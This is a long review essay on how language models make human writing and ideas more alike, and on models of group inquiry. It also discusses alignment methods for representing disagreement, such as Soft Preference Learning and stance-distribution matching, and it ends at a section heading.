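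De Rooij and Biskjaer found the effect strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they listed creative uses for an everyday object. Dolan suggests that people rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when a task calls for a specific solution. In the arithmetic above, that would raise the share of suggestions accepted. The model might also repeat itself more on such tasks, and the pooled results don't separate these two explanations.

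Every study in de Rooij and Biskjaer's review had to compare people using AI with people working without it. The average therefore measures the effect of using AI, and it can't show how much of that effect would remain with a base model.

The review also includes a few studies that gave people new creative tasks after they had stopped using AI. Their ideas still tended to be more alike, though De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. They compare the result to fixation, a well-known psychological effect in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterwards. Padmakumar and He found no such change in the text people typed themselves, but their sessions were short and writers kept switching between conditions. If the effect does persist, people may carry the ideas a model often suggests into work they do without it.

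### Suggestions from another culture

Writing could become more similar because everyone moves towards a common middle or because one group moves towards another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested for the second pattern in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They randomly assigned 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all lifelong residents of their own country, to write with or without autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

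Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. When someone in the AI group paused for a tenth of a second, the model offered up to ten words to continue the sentence. Its most frequent suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. The suggestions changed what they wrote about, such as the foods they chose, and how they wrote about it. Indian participants who used AI described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might.

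The Indian participants also relied more on the model, which supplied 53% of the characters in their texts, compared with 42% for the Americans. Both groups finished about a third faster with AI, with no significant difference in time saved. The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency refers to the gain per accepted suggestion, and the Indian participants accepted more of them.

The researchers also argue that the suggestions suited Indian participants less well, because Indian participants edited or deleted accepted suggestions in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The evidence for this difference is weak. The researchers tested it by drawing 100 random resamples from each group's data and treating them as new observations, which makes chance differences look significant. Participants completed only 260 tasks with AI, and a four-point gap could easily arise by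 chance in a sample that small.

In a preliminary check, GPT-4o gave Western suggestions by default and Indian ones when the text already on the page had an Indian context. A chatbot user can correct this default by saying where they live, but autocomplete has no place for such an instruction, so the writer has to type enough of the answer for the model to pick up the context.

The experiment shows that a shared tool can affect groups unequally, which an average similarity score for all users would miss. The effect on Indian writers may be larger than measured, since Indians who do paid tasks on an international online platform probably know American culture better than most Indians do. The experiment doesn't show that alignment caused the Western default. GPT-4o learned from a lot of American text before any preference training, and an English-language base model might also suggest Christmas.

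### What a rewrite removes

Many people use a model to polish a finished draft. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) studied this practice as part of an analysis of more than 880,000 texts. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. The prompts were neutral, such as requests to rephrase a text or correct its grammar.

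Sourati and colleagues combined several features of each text into a score for writing complexity and compared how widely the scores varied before and after. They report statistically significant falls in variance of 21% to 50%. This means that plain and elaborate writers have moved closer together, even if the average stays the same.

For two of the requests, the paper gives figures for each model and kind of text, making 12 comparisons. Variance fell by between 16% and 51% in 11 of them, though the smallest fall was not significant. In the other, where Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%. Rewriting therefore usually narrows the range of styles, but the effect depends on the model and the request.

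The rewrites mostly kept the original content, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Such scores can miss details that matter in fiction. In one example, a prisoner struggles against leather straps that tie him to a wooden chair. A rewrite for conciseness keeps the struggle but omits that the straps are leather and the chair is wooden.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a text hides its author's traits. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to the rewritten ones. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average, a large drop for classifiers that had been only moderately better than guessing. For age group, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, while guessing scores 0.244, so about 85% of the advantage over guessing disappeared. For political affiliation, gender,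 personality, empathy and moral values, between 36% and 52% of that advantage disappeared.

After rewriting, the classifiers' errors also skewed towards labelling authors as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. This fits the concern that models favour some groups' ways of writing. But the classifiers were not trained on rewritten text, so they may have misclassified polished prose in general. A classifier trained on rewritten text might still detect some traits from different clues.

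A further analysis examined known links between word choice and personal traits. Some clearly weakened. Women used more negative emotion words than men in the original texts, and rewriting shrank the difference by almost two thirds. Other links that the researchers count as lost barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant.

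No human writers took part in these rewriting tests, so the results describe what happens when people accept every change the model makes. Users who reject some changes or restore their own phrases will lose less of their style, and how much less depends on how carefully they read the rewrite.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues also looked for changes in what people published by tracking the monthly variance in writing complexity in Reddit stories, computer-science abstracts and articles from Patch, a network of US local news sites. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for the news articles.

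Their statistical model separates the trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from a jump at the release and a change in the trend afterwards. They also used a detection program to estimate the share of AI-written text each month. They then used a Granger causality test to check whether earlier values of this share, combined with past variance, predicted variance better than past variance alone.

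| | Sudden drop at release | Downward change in trend afterwards | AI share helps predict variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-science abstracts | No | Yes | Yes, using 5 months of history |
| Reddit stories | No | Yes | Yes, using 20 months of history |
| Local news | Yes | Yes, barely significant | No |

Variance fell after the release in all three sources, which is evidence that writing became more uniform, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. The paper's discussion describes an immediate shock, but only local news shows one, and local news is also the only source in which AI use didn't predict later variance. In the abstracts, variance was already falling before the release, though it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. The Reddit prediction uses 20 months of history, but only about two years of data follow the release, which leaves very little data for the test.

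A before-and-after comparison can show that something changed around a date and that an existing trend doesn't fully account for it, but it can't rule out other changes at around the same time. The people who post stories on Reddit may have changed, or a rush of new researchers into AI may have altered how abstracts read. ChatGPT also became available to nearly everyone at once, so there is no similar group of writers who went without it. Comparing forums that banned AI with forums that allowed it would help, as would following the same authors over several years.

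Another difficulty is that the detection program flags text as AI-written when its wording is predictable to a language model. If human writers adopted a more conventional style for reasons unrelated to AI, the program might flag more of their work in the same months that variance fell. The program rarely flags human text in benchmark tests, which limits this problem, but a false positive rate of a few percent could still matter in months when AI text was rare.

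Even if ChatGPT did cause the change, the comparison couldn't separate three possible reasons that arrived together with its release: the model's post-training, the huge number of people using the same model, and their freedom to accept as much of its text as they liked. Sourati and colleagues attribute the uniformity to pretraining as well as alignment, but their data don't test either explanation.

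De Rooij and Biskjaer's review includes a few other comparisons of this type, of published essays and visual art from before and after AI tools became common. These also show a small but significant loss of variety. They make it less likely that the effect occurs only in laboratories, though they are open to many of the same objections.

### When AI ideas increase variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They asked 844 volunteers from 48 countries to think of creative uses for a tire, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of pants. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all six examples came from people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated.

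The human examples were the latest answers from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas could pass from person to person. Each chain restarted after 20 responses. This let the researchers measure how variety changed as people built on one another's work.

In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, participants who saw many AI ideas produced answers that were collectively more varied than those in the control condition. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. Seeing only a few AI ideas had a much smaller effect without labels (0.11) and no significant positive effect with them. The originality of individual answers, as scored by another AI model, didn't differ between conditions.

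In the control condition, answers became more alike along each chain as participants picked up one another's ideas. With many AI examples, answers stopped becoming more alike and may have become slightly more varied. The AI ideas seem to have kept the group from converging on its own favourites.

This doesn't contradict Doshi and Hauser, because the comparison groups differ. Their unaided writers worked alone, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' control participants had just read six ideas from other people. By the earlier arithmetic, a model makes writing more alike only if its suggestions are more repetitive than what people would otherwise write. When people are already copying one another, even a repetitive model may add variety. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants also had to write their own ideas after seeing the AI's, so they had less opportunity to accept a suggestion unchanged.

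It is less clear that the AI ideas themselves caused the effect. Each one replaced a recent idea from the same chain, so any outside idea might have had the same effect. The researchers could have tested this by filling those places with old ideas from unrelated people, which they already had because they used them to start each chain.

In the same study, seeing more AI ideas led participants who considered themselves less creative to copy AI more, but labeling the ideas weakened this effect. Participants who considered themselves highly creative responded similarly with or without labels. When labels were present, people also copied AI more for objects that were harder to think about, but this may be a coincidence because the study used only five objects.

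Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that many more people probably read AI text than write with AI. If reading it among human ideas adds variety while writing with it removes variety, the overall effect on a community will depend on how its members use the model. It will also depend on whether they all receive the same suggestions. A company could vary its model's instructions or personas from user to user. If that made the suggestions less repetitive, then by the same arithmetic users' work should become less alike, even if everyone kept the same tool and accepted as much of its text.

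## Models of group inquiry: when less variety does harm

Evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike doesn't show that people know less as a result. Philosophers and economists have studied whether less variety leads to less knowledge, using arguments and simple models of groups searching for an answer. In several of these models, a group can agree on an answer too early, but the size of the risk depends on how hard the question is and whether evidence against that answer keeps arriving.

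### Why keep a minority view alive

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). A silenced opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes that they can't be wrong. A mostly false opinion may still contain some truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even if the prevailing view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Eventually its meaning fades and it stops influencing how they live.

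The last two reasons apply even when the dissenters are wrong, so they count against a chatbot that gives only the correct answer to a disputed question. A chatbot that sets out both sides does better. But Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, and an assistant's survey of the debate falls short of that standard.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) reviews modern research that supports part of Mill's case. People who disagree expect reasons from each other, so each side looks for more evidence and checks the other's more carefully. Learning that well-informed people disagree is also a reason to be less confident. AI developers lose this evidence of disagreement when they record only the raters' majority vote. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diverse perspectives to help most on complex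 or uncertain tasks and to matter little on routine ones.

Mill was mainly concerned with what people believe. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), asked what scientists should work on, and argued that a community can do better when some members pursue the less promising theory. Suppose ten scientists can choose between approach A, which has a 60% chance of being right, and approach B, which has a 30% chance. At most one approach is right, and each scientist who works on the right one has a 30% chance of proving it. If all ten choose A, the group succeeds 58% of the time. If four choose B instead, it succeeds 76% of the time. Splitting up helps because the tenth person on A adds less than one percentage point to the group's chance of success, while the first person on B adds nine.

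Kitcher argued that ambition can produce such a split. Suppose one person on the successful approach wins a prize, with equal odds for everyone on it. A scientist who is one of ten on A has a 5.8% chance of winning, but would have a 9% chance alone on B. Two of the ten would move to B, which raises the group's success rate to 72%.

### How sharing results can mislead a group

Kitcher's solution requires scientists to work on theories they think are wrong. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, looked for another way to keep a group's efforts varied. In his model, which he took from the economists Bala and Goyal, researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher starts with a random estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better. Every round then has three steps:

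1. Researchers who think the new treatment is probably better try it, and the rest use the old one.
2. Each researcher sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. Each researcher updates their estimate by Bayes' rule.

Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if everyone mistakenly abandons the new treatment, the group can't correct the mistake.

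Zollman gives an example with four researchers. The new treatment is better, but C and D, who try it, both get disappointing results. A disappointing result has a probability of 40% if the new treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. The table shows each researcher's estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | Before | After seeing only their own results | After seeing everyone's results |
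|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If the researchers share their results, all four estimates fall below 50% and the group gives up on the better treatment. If they don't, D continues with it and may get more typical results next time. Two unlucky results like these occur together 16% of the time.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each size and type of network. In the cycle, researchers form a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. The wheel adds one researcher to the ring who is connected to everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network.

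In a complete network, a run of bad luck reaches everyone at once, whereas in a cycle it affects only a few people and others keep testing. In groups of six, about four times as many people switched treatments after a disappointing round in the complete network as in the most reliable one. But good results also spread slowly in a sparse network, so the reliable networks took much longer to reach the right answer. If the old treatment is better, every network eventually settles on it, and the connections affect only how quickly.

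The history of stomach ulcers resembles the model. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacteria poorly. Researchers returned to the idea only around 1980, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it was right.

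Of Zollman's three networks, the wheel most resembles a field in which everyone consults the same chatbot, but only loosely. The researcher at the hub contributes experimental results, while a chatbot mostly passes on conclusions other people have drawn.

### Only when the question is hard

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sparse networks help only in "a small parameter range". Zollman's two treatments had success rates of 50% and 50.1%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. At those rates, the better treatment looks worse in about 46% of batches, compared with fewer than 3% if it works 53% of the time.

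Rosenstock and colleagues found that in groups of six, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and to almost nothing at 53%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle took 1,977.

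They also argue that there is always a better remedy than cutting connections, such as collecting more data, recruiting more people or having members sometimes test the option they think is worse. In a related model where agents did this kind of testing, complete networks did better than cycles, though that advantage also shrank when the options were easier to tell apart.

In all their simulations, a group needed transient diversity, a period in which its members disagree and test different options before they agree. Sparse networks are just one way to get it, and easy questions need less of it. So the criticism weakens the case for isolating researchers from one another but leaves much of the case for variety. The criticism also makes the model hard to apply to AI, because nobody has measured whether the questions people ask chatbots involve options as close as 50% and 50.1%. Some medical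 and social questions may, since the effects are small and the data noisy, but most everyday questions don't.

### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a group of varied problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. In their simulation, agents search for the highest value on a ring of points with random values. Each agent has three step sizes. An agent with steps of 2, 5 and 9, for example, checks the points 2, 5 and 9 places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can find a higher value. Hong and Page ranked the agents by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the top ten with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team typically reached higher values.

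The best agents tend to have similar steps, so they get stuck in the same places. If nine agents with steps of 2, 5 and 9 have stopped at a point where the only improvement is 7 places ahead, adding a tenth with the same steps won't help, but adding a weaker agent with a step of 7 will.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem comparing a random team with the top performers from an enormous pool. It assumes that the best single agent sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever an agent gets stuck short of the optimum, some other agent can make progress. In a pool that large, the top performers are effectively copies of the best agent, so they get stuck where that agent does, while a large enough random team has a member who can help at each of those points. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem was false as stated and that, once corrected, it did little more than restate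 its assumptions. She also argued that Hong and Page's simulation showed that randomness helps in a search, which computer scientists already knew, and showed nothing about diversity among people.

Her criticism of the theorem is convincing, but her objection to the simulation is weaker, because randomness helps there by making it unlikely that ten agents share the same steps. However, the simulation's design also puts ability at an unfair disadvantage. The values on the ring follow no pattern, so an agent can't have skill that carries over from one problem to another, as a doctor's or engineer's does. Every agent also recognizes a better solution immediately, which people can rarely do with political questions.

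The voting results from Olmo 3 are a more realistic test. More varied answers made voting more useful, but the finished Think model still easily beat the base model on school mathematics, so variety helped there less than ability did.

### Knowledge collapse

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asks whether people will stop looking for uncommon knowledge once AI makes common knowledge easy to get. His model represents knowledge as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up the public's picture of the curve.

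People earn more when their sample brings the public's picture closer to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more rewarding as others neglect it. Everyone sees what both kinds of sample have recently earned and adjusts their expectations, quickly or slowly depending on the setting. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over that assumes the public's picture covers everything there is to know and searches only within that range.

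Peterson measures the gap between the public's picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. The gap was smaller when people adjusted their expectations quickly.

These results depend on how narrow the AI is. Peterson's default cuts off everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which removes over 40% of the curve. When the cut-off was two standard deviations, the AI left out only very rare ideas and the effect was minimal. Without new generations, the tails thinned but the loss didn't get worse over time, so the progressive collapse requires people to mistake what their predecessors knew for all there is to know.

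Peterson's evidence about real models is a small illustration. He had Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B list twenty languages 100 times each. They named Italian, which about 68 million people speak, 508 times. They named a sign language once, although about 72 million people use one. As with the models that kept writing about Einstein, such a list shows only what a model offers unprompted. Users who know that something is missing can therefore ask for it, but Peterson's new generations don't know that anything is missing. His argument concerns language models in general, so default alignment makes the problem worse only to the extent that it narrows what people get from them.

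*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a later model with a similar name, describes a different danger. It assumes that people who work out their own problems also add a little to what their whole community knows. When AI gives good tailored advice, people have less reason to make this effort, so the community's shared knowledge shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, effort and knowledge can decline together. More varied answers wouldn't obviously help, because the loss comes from people learning less for themselves.

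*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. It also says their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Neither of these models includes an AI that learns from its users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the feedback loop in which AIs learn from people who have learned from AIs. They fear that this loop will make a population certain of something false.

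In one mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with some random error. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and each person then combines the report with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier beliefs. The AI makes the same mistake about what people tell it, so both count old evidence again and again.

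The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and each person's trust in the AI, where a trust of 1 means taking the other's belief at full weight. If this product is above 1, each round of feedback amplifies old evidence faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. If it is below 1, the amplification dies out and everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking and the AI's own sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

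The theorem shows that the group will miss the exact truth, but the locked-in value could still be quite close, because an AI that combines many people's measurements cancels out much of their random error. The clearer harm is false certainty, which prevents the group from correcting the value later.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions that were taken from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read and summarized all their opinions. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

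This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. An authority that only averaged the group's opinions should have pulled them towards the middle, but on one topic opinions started balanced around 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and finished at about 0.9. That drift suggests GPT-4.1 Nano favoured one side or exaggerated the majority. The agents were also told how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

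For real-world data, Qiu and colleagues used about 838,000 WildChat conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend also turned suddenly downward at all three switches to a newer model version that they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety showed a downward change after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

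The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at some tasks and so attract different requests. A user who raises fewer moral topics with a chatbot hasn't necessarily lost any beliefs. The data also can't show that the newer versions learned opinions from people whom earlier versions had influenced, which is the distinctive part of the hypothesis.

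That kind of influence would be hard to trace. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made, then writes an article about them unaided. A program that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, but a later model could still learn ChatGPT's list from it. The same can happen when writers rely on Google's top results, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

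People can also break the loop by checking answers against experience. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI that follows the population's average. Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution, is that copying may leave a population no better off even though it is easier than learning firsthand, because copiers rely on someone else to keep learning about a changing world. In the simulations, the paradox remained when the AI was added, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

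### When agreement is a gain

Agreement is useful when people benefit from all doing the same thing, as with units of measurement or file formats. It is also useful for settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, where anyone with a thermometer can catch an error.

Zollman's researchers go wrong because their choices determine what they can learn. Doctors who all abandon an effective treatment won't find out that it works, whereas astronomers who all accept the wrong date for an eclipse will find out when it fails to appear. Shared chatbot advice is therefore riskier when it affects which experiments people run, sources they read or designs they build than when it concerns something they will observe anyway. Variety is also more useful when conditions change. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) uses a model of social networks to suggest that groups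 with more varied behaviour can detect a change sooner, but that fast communication makes such variety hard to maintain.

Even on open questions, disagreement can last too long. Wu and O'Connor point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023) that the conditions that keep scientists' methods varied can also delay agreement on a theory that works. In medicine, people can die because of such a delay. Adding dissent also doesn't guarantee that anyone reconsiders. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested this in groups of AI agents. With GPT-4o mini, the results matched the prediction that temporary diversity helps and permanent diversity hurts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, temporary diversity helped only when the agents revised their views as well as their wording.

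Members of a group can try different approaches even when they hold the same beliefs. Kitcher's argument works even if all ten scientists agree that approach A is twice as likely to be right as approach B. An assistant could give each of them that same estimate and still do harm by advising all ten to work on A.

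## Targets that specify how a model should represent disagreement

An assistant that recommends the same approach to ten scientists has no rule for questions on which people would benefit from different answers. A developer can write such a rule into the alignment target. Sorensen and colleagues describe three candidates: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Researchers have tried training models for each, mostly in small experiments. A well-chosen prompt also recovers a good deal of the lost variety without further training.

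### One question under three targets

A model has Overton pluralism if it gives every reasonable answer to a question, usually by combining them in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Steerable pluralism means a model can answer from a requested perspective, such as a value or a school of thought. Distributional pluralism means a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

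Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. They suppose that 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current rules.

| Target | What the assistant does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions in one response | It leaves out no reasonable position |
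| Steerable | Argues from a priority in the prompt, such as access for people with limited mobility | The answer follows from that priority |
| Distributional | Favours broad expansion in 50% of conversations, exemptions in 30% and the current rules in 20% | The shares match the population's |

An assistant can't meet the Overton and distributional targets on the same prompt. If it surveys all three positions every time, it never answers as a typical resident would. If it takes one side in each conversation, no user sees the full range. But a developer can use different targets for different requests. Sorensen and colleagues see Overton pluralism as useful for giving advice, steerable pluralism for customized tools, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before running it.

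Steering combines more easily with the other two because it applies only when the prompt specifies a perspective. It becomes ambiguous when that perspective belongs to a group. People with limited mobility disagree about car-free streets too, so an assistant that answers as one of them could give their most common view every time or vary its answers to match the distribution of views in the group.

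### Whose views, and which ones

The percentages in the example depend on whom the city asks. Residents, suburban commuters and the country as a whole would probably give different ones. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match, and that for many open-ended requests nobody has recorded how often people give each answer.

Matching a large population can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people choose an option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall share of 50% right, although 60% of its answers for each group would have to change to match it. In their review, Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both a target and the people whose views defined success. The four that tested Overton pluralism all used a general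 population, so none checked whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group.

The Overton target also requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Under the second condition, a popular falsehood can count as reasonable. If a quarter of the public believed that a safe vaccine caused autism, a model could present that claim as one of two reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger of false balance. They suggest that a model state how much support each answer has, though they note that current models do this poorly. They also allow developers to exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety.

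Dropping the popularity condition for factual questions would avoid most of the problem. A model could then mention a widespread false belief while saying that it is false. The rule is harder to apply to a question like whether to make streets car-free, where people disagree partly about the effect on local shops and partly about whose convenience matters more.

### Keeping the raters' disagreement

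Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, changes the training objective so that it doesn't exaggerate the majority's preferences as much. The method splits the usual KL penalty into entropy, which measures how widely the trained model spreads its answers, and cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely those answers were, on average, under the base model. With a separate weight for each, it maximizes

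average reward + e × entropy(π) − c × cross-entropy(π, base)

If e and c both equal 1/β, this is the ordinary objective. In general, the solution is

π(y) = base(y)^(c/e) × exp(r(y)/e) / Z

The weight on entropy, e, now determines how strongly a difference in reward affects the probabilities. Slocum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. The table applies their formula to this survey, assuming the base model gives all four answers equally often.

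| Answer | People surveyed | Ordinary objective, β = 10 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 55% | over 99.99% | 81% | 55% |
| Expand education and training | 20% | under 0.01% | 11% | 20% |
| Universal basic income | 15% | under 0.01% | 6% | 15% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 10% | under 0.01% | 3% | 10% |

At e = 1, the model reproduces the survey. This achieves distributional pluralism if the raters are the population the developer wants to represent.

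The formula also suggests why more variety can reduce quality. Suppose the base model is a million times less likely to write a garbled answer than a fluent one. The ordinary objective keeps the base model's full factor of a million. If e is twice c, that factor shrinks to a thousand, and if e is ten times c, it shrinks to about four. Avoiding bad answers then depends nearly entirely on the reward.

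Slocum and colleagues tested a version of the method that, like DPO, trains directly on preference pairs. They trained Mistral-7B on a public preference dataset, kept c at 0.1 and raised e in steps from 0.1 to 1.1. For comparison, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and raised its sampling temperature. Their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, and in six of them it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

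When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. With e at twice c, the names and plots varied more, but one of the printed stories includes a character, Brenden, whose part in the plot makes no sense. Quality kept falling at higher settings, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, whereas at high temperatures they did. The best results came from settings between the ordinary objective and full proportionality, which fits the view that some of the raters' disagreement is error.

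A single value of e applies to every prompt, so raising it to get more varied poems and political answers also makes the model less decisive about arithmetic. The extra variety helped only on hard problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest school mathematics problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed standard DPO by 10%.

### Setting the shares in advance

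Dierking and colleagues propose a method that lets the developer choose how often each perspective appears, whatever the raters prefer. They call it stance-distribution matching. The developer writes down a target q, such as 60% for one perspective and 40% for the other. If p is the share of each perspective in the model's answers, training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, base) − (1/η) × KL(p, q)

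A smaller η holds the model closer to the target. Dierking and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the extra penalty changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary RLHF. The method can therefore restore variety in the perspectives but not in how each one is expressed, so every argument for car-free streets might still read much the same.

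The optimal share of each perspective s is a compromise between its share under ordinary RLHF and its share in the target:

p(s) ∝ RLHF share(s)^(1 − w) × q(s)^w, where w = β/(β + η)

In the earlier example, raters split 60/40 and ordinary RLHF at β = 10 gives the majority view 98.3% of the answers. A 60/40 target lowers that share to 90% at η = 10 and to 68% at η = 1. As β increases, the share stays below 70% at η = 1 but approaches 99% at η = 10, so a loose penalty can leave the minority view with only about 1% of the answers. A developer who wanted to guarantee each view a minimum share would need to fix that minimum directly.

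One AI judge decides which prompts involve the chosen disagreement, and another rates the stance of each answer. Estimating each stance's share of the answers separately for every prompt would take many samples, so Dierking and colleagues pool the ratings across all relevant prompts and compare the overall shares with the target. They argue that this is also the more natural goal, because users need the right proportions of perspectives across the model's answers, not a model whose stance changes each time it gets the same question.

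Pooling partly addresses the objection that a random stance doesn't help any individual user, such as a resident deciding how to vote on car-free streets. Under a pooled target, the model can take a consistent position on each question as long as the positions balance overall. But a perspective can then be missing from every answer to a particular question. For example, the model might favour drivers whenever someone asks about street closures and pedestrians whenever someone asks about parking.

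Random variation makes more sense when the benefit goes to a group. If ten scientists do best by splitting six to four between two approaches, a developer could set that split as the target, even though all ten would pick the same approach in a survey. Random variation also does little harm in creative work, where a user who dislikes one poem can ask for another.

Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two preliminary experiments with Llama 3 8B. They rewarded the model for taking one side on one cultural dimension and set a target mix on another. In both experiments the model adopted the rewarded side by default, and its answers on the other dimension moved closer to the target. Because the reward and the target were on separate dimensions, the experiments largely avoided the harder case, in which raters dislike the view that the target protects.

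Where a survey exists, a developer can train a model on the survey's percentages instead of a reward. Jo did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the OpinionQA questions. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Choosing one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17 without training, so about half the improvement could have come from making the model less certain. The training carried over better to topics more closely related to those it covered.

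### Rewarding coverage of viewpoints

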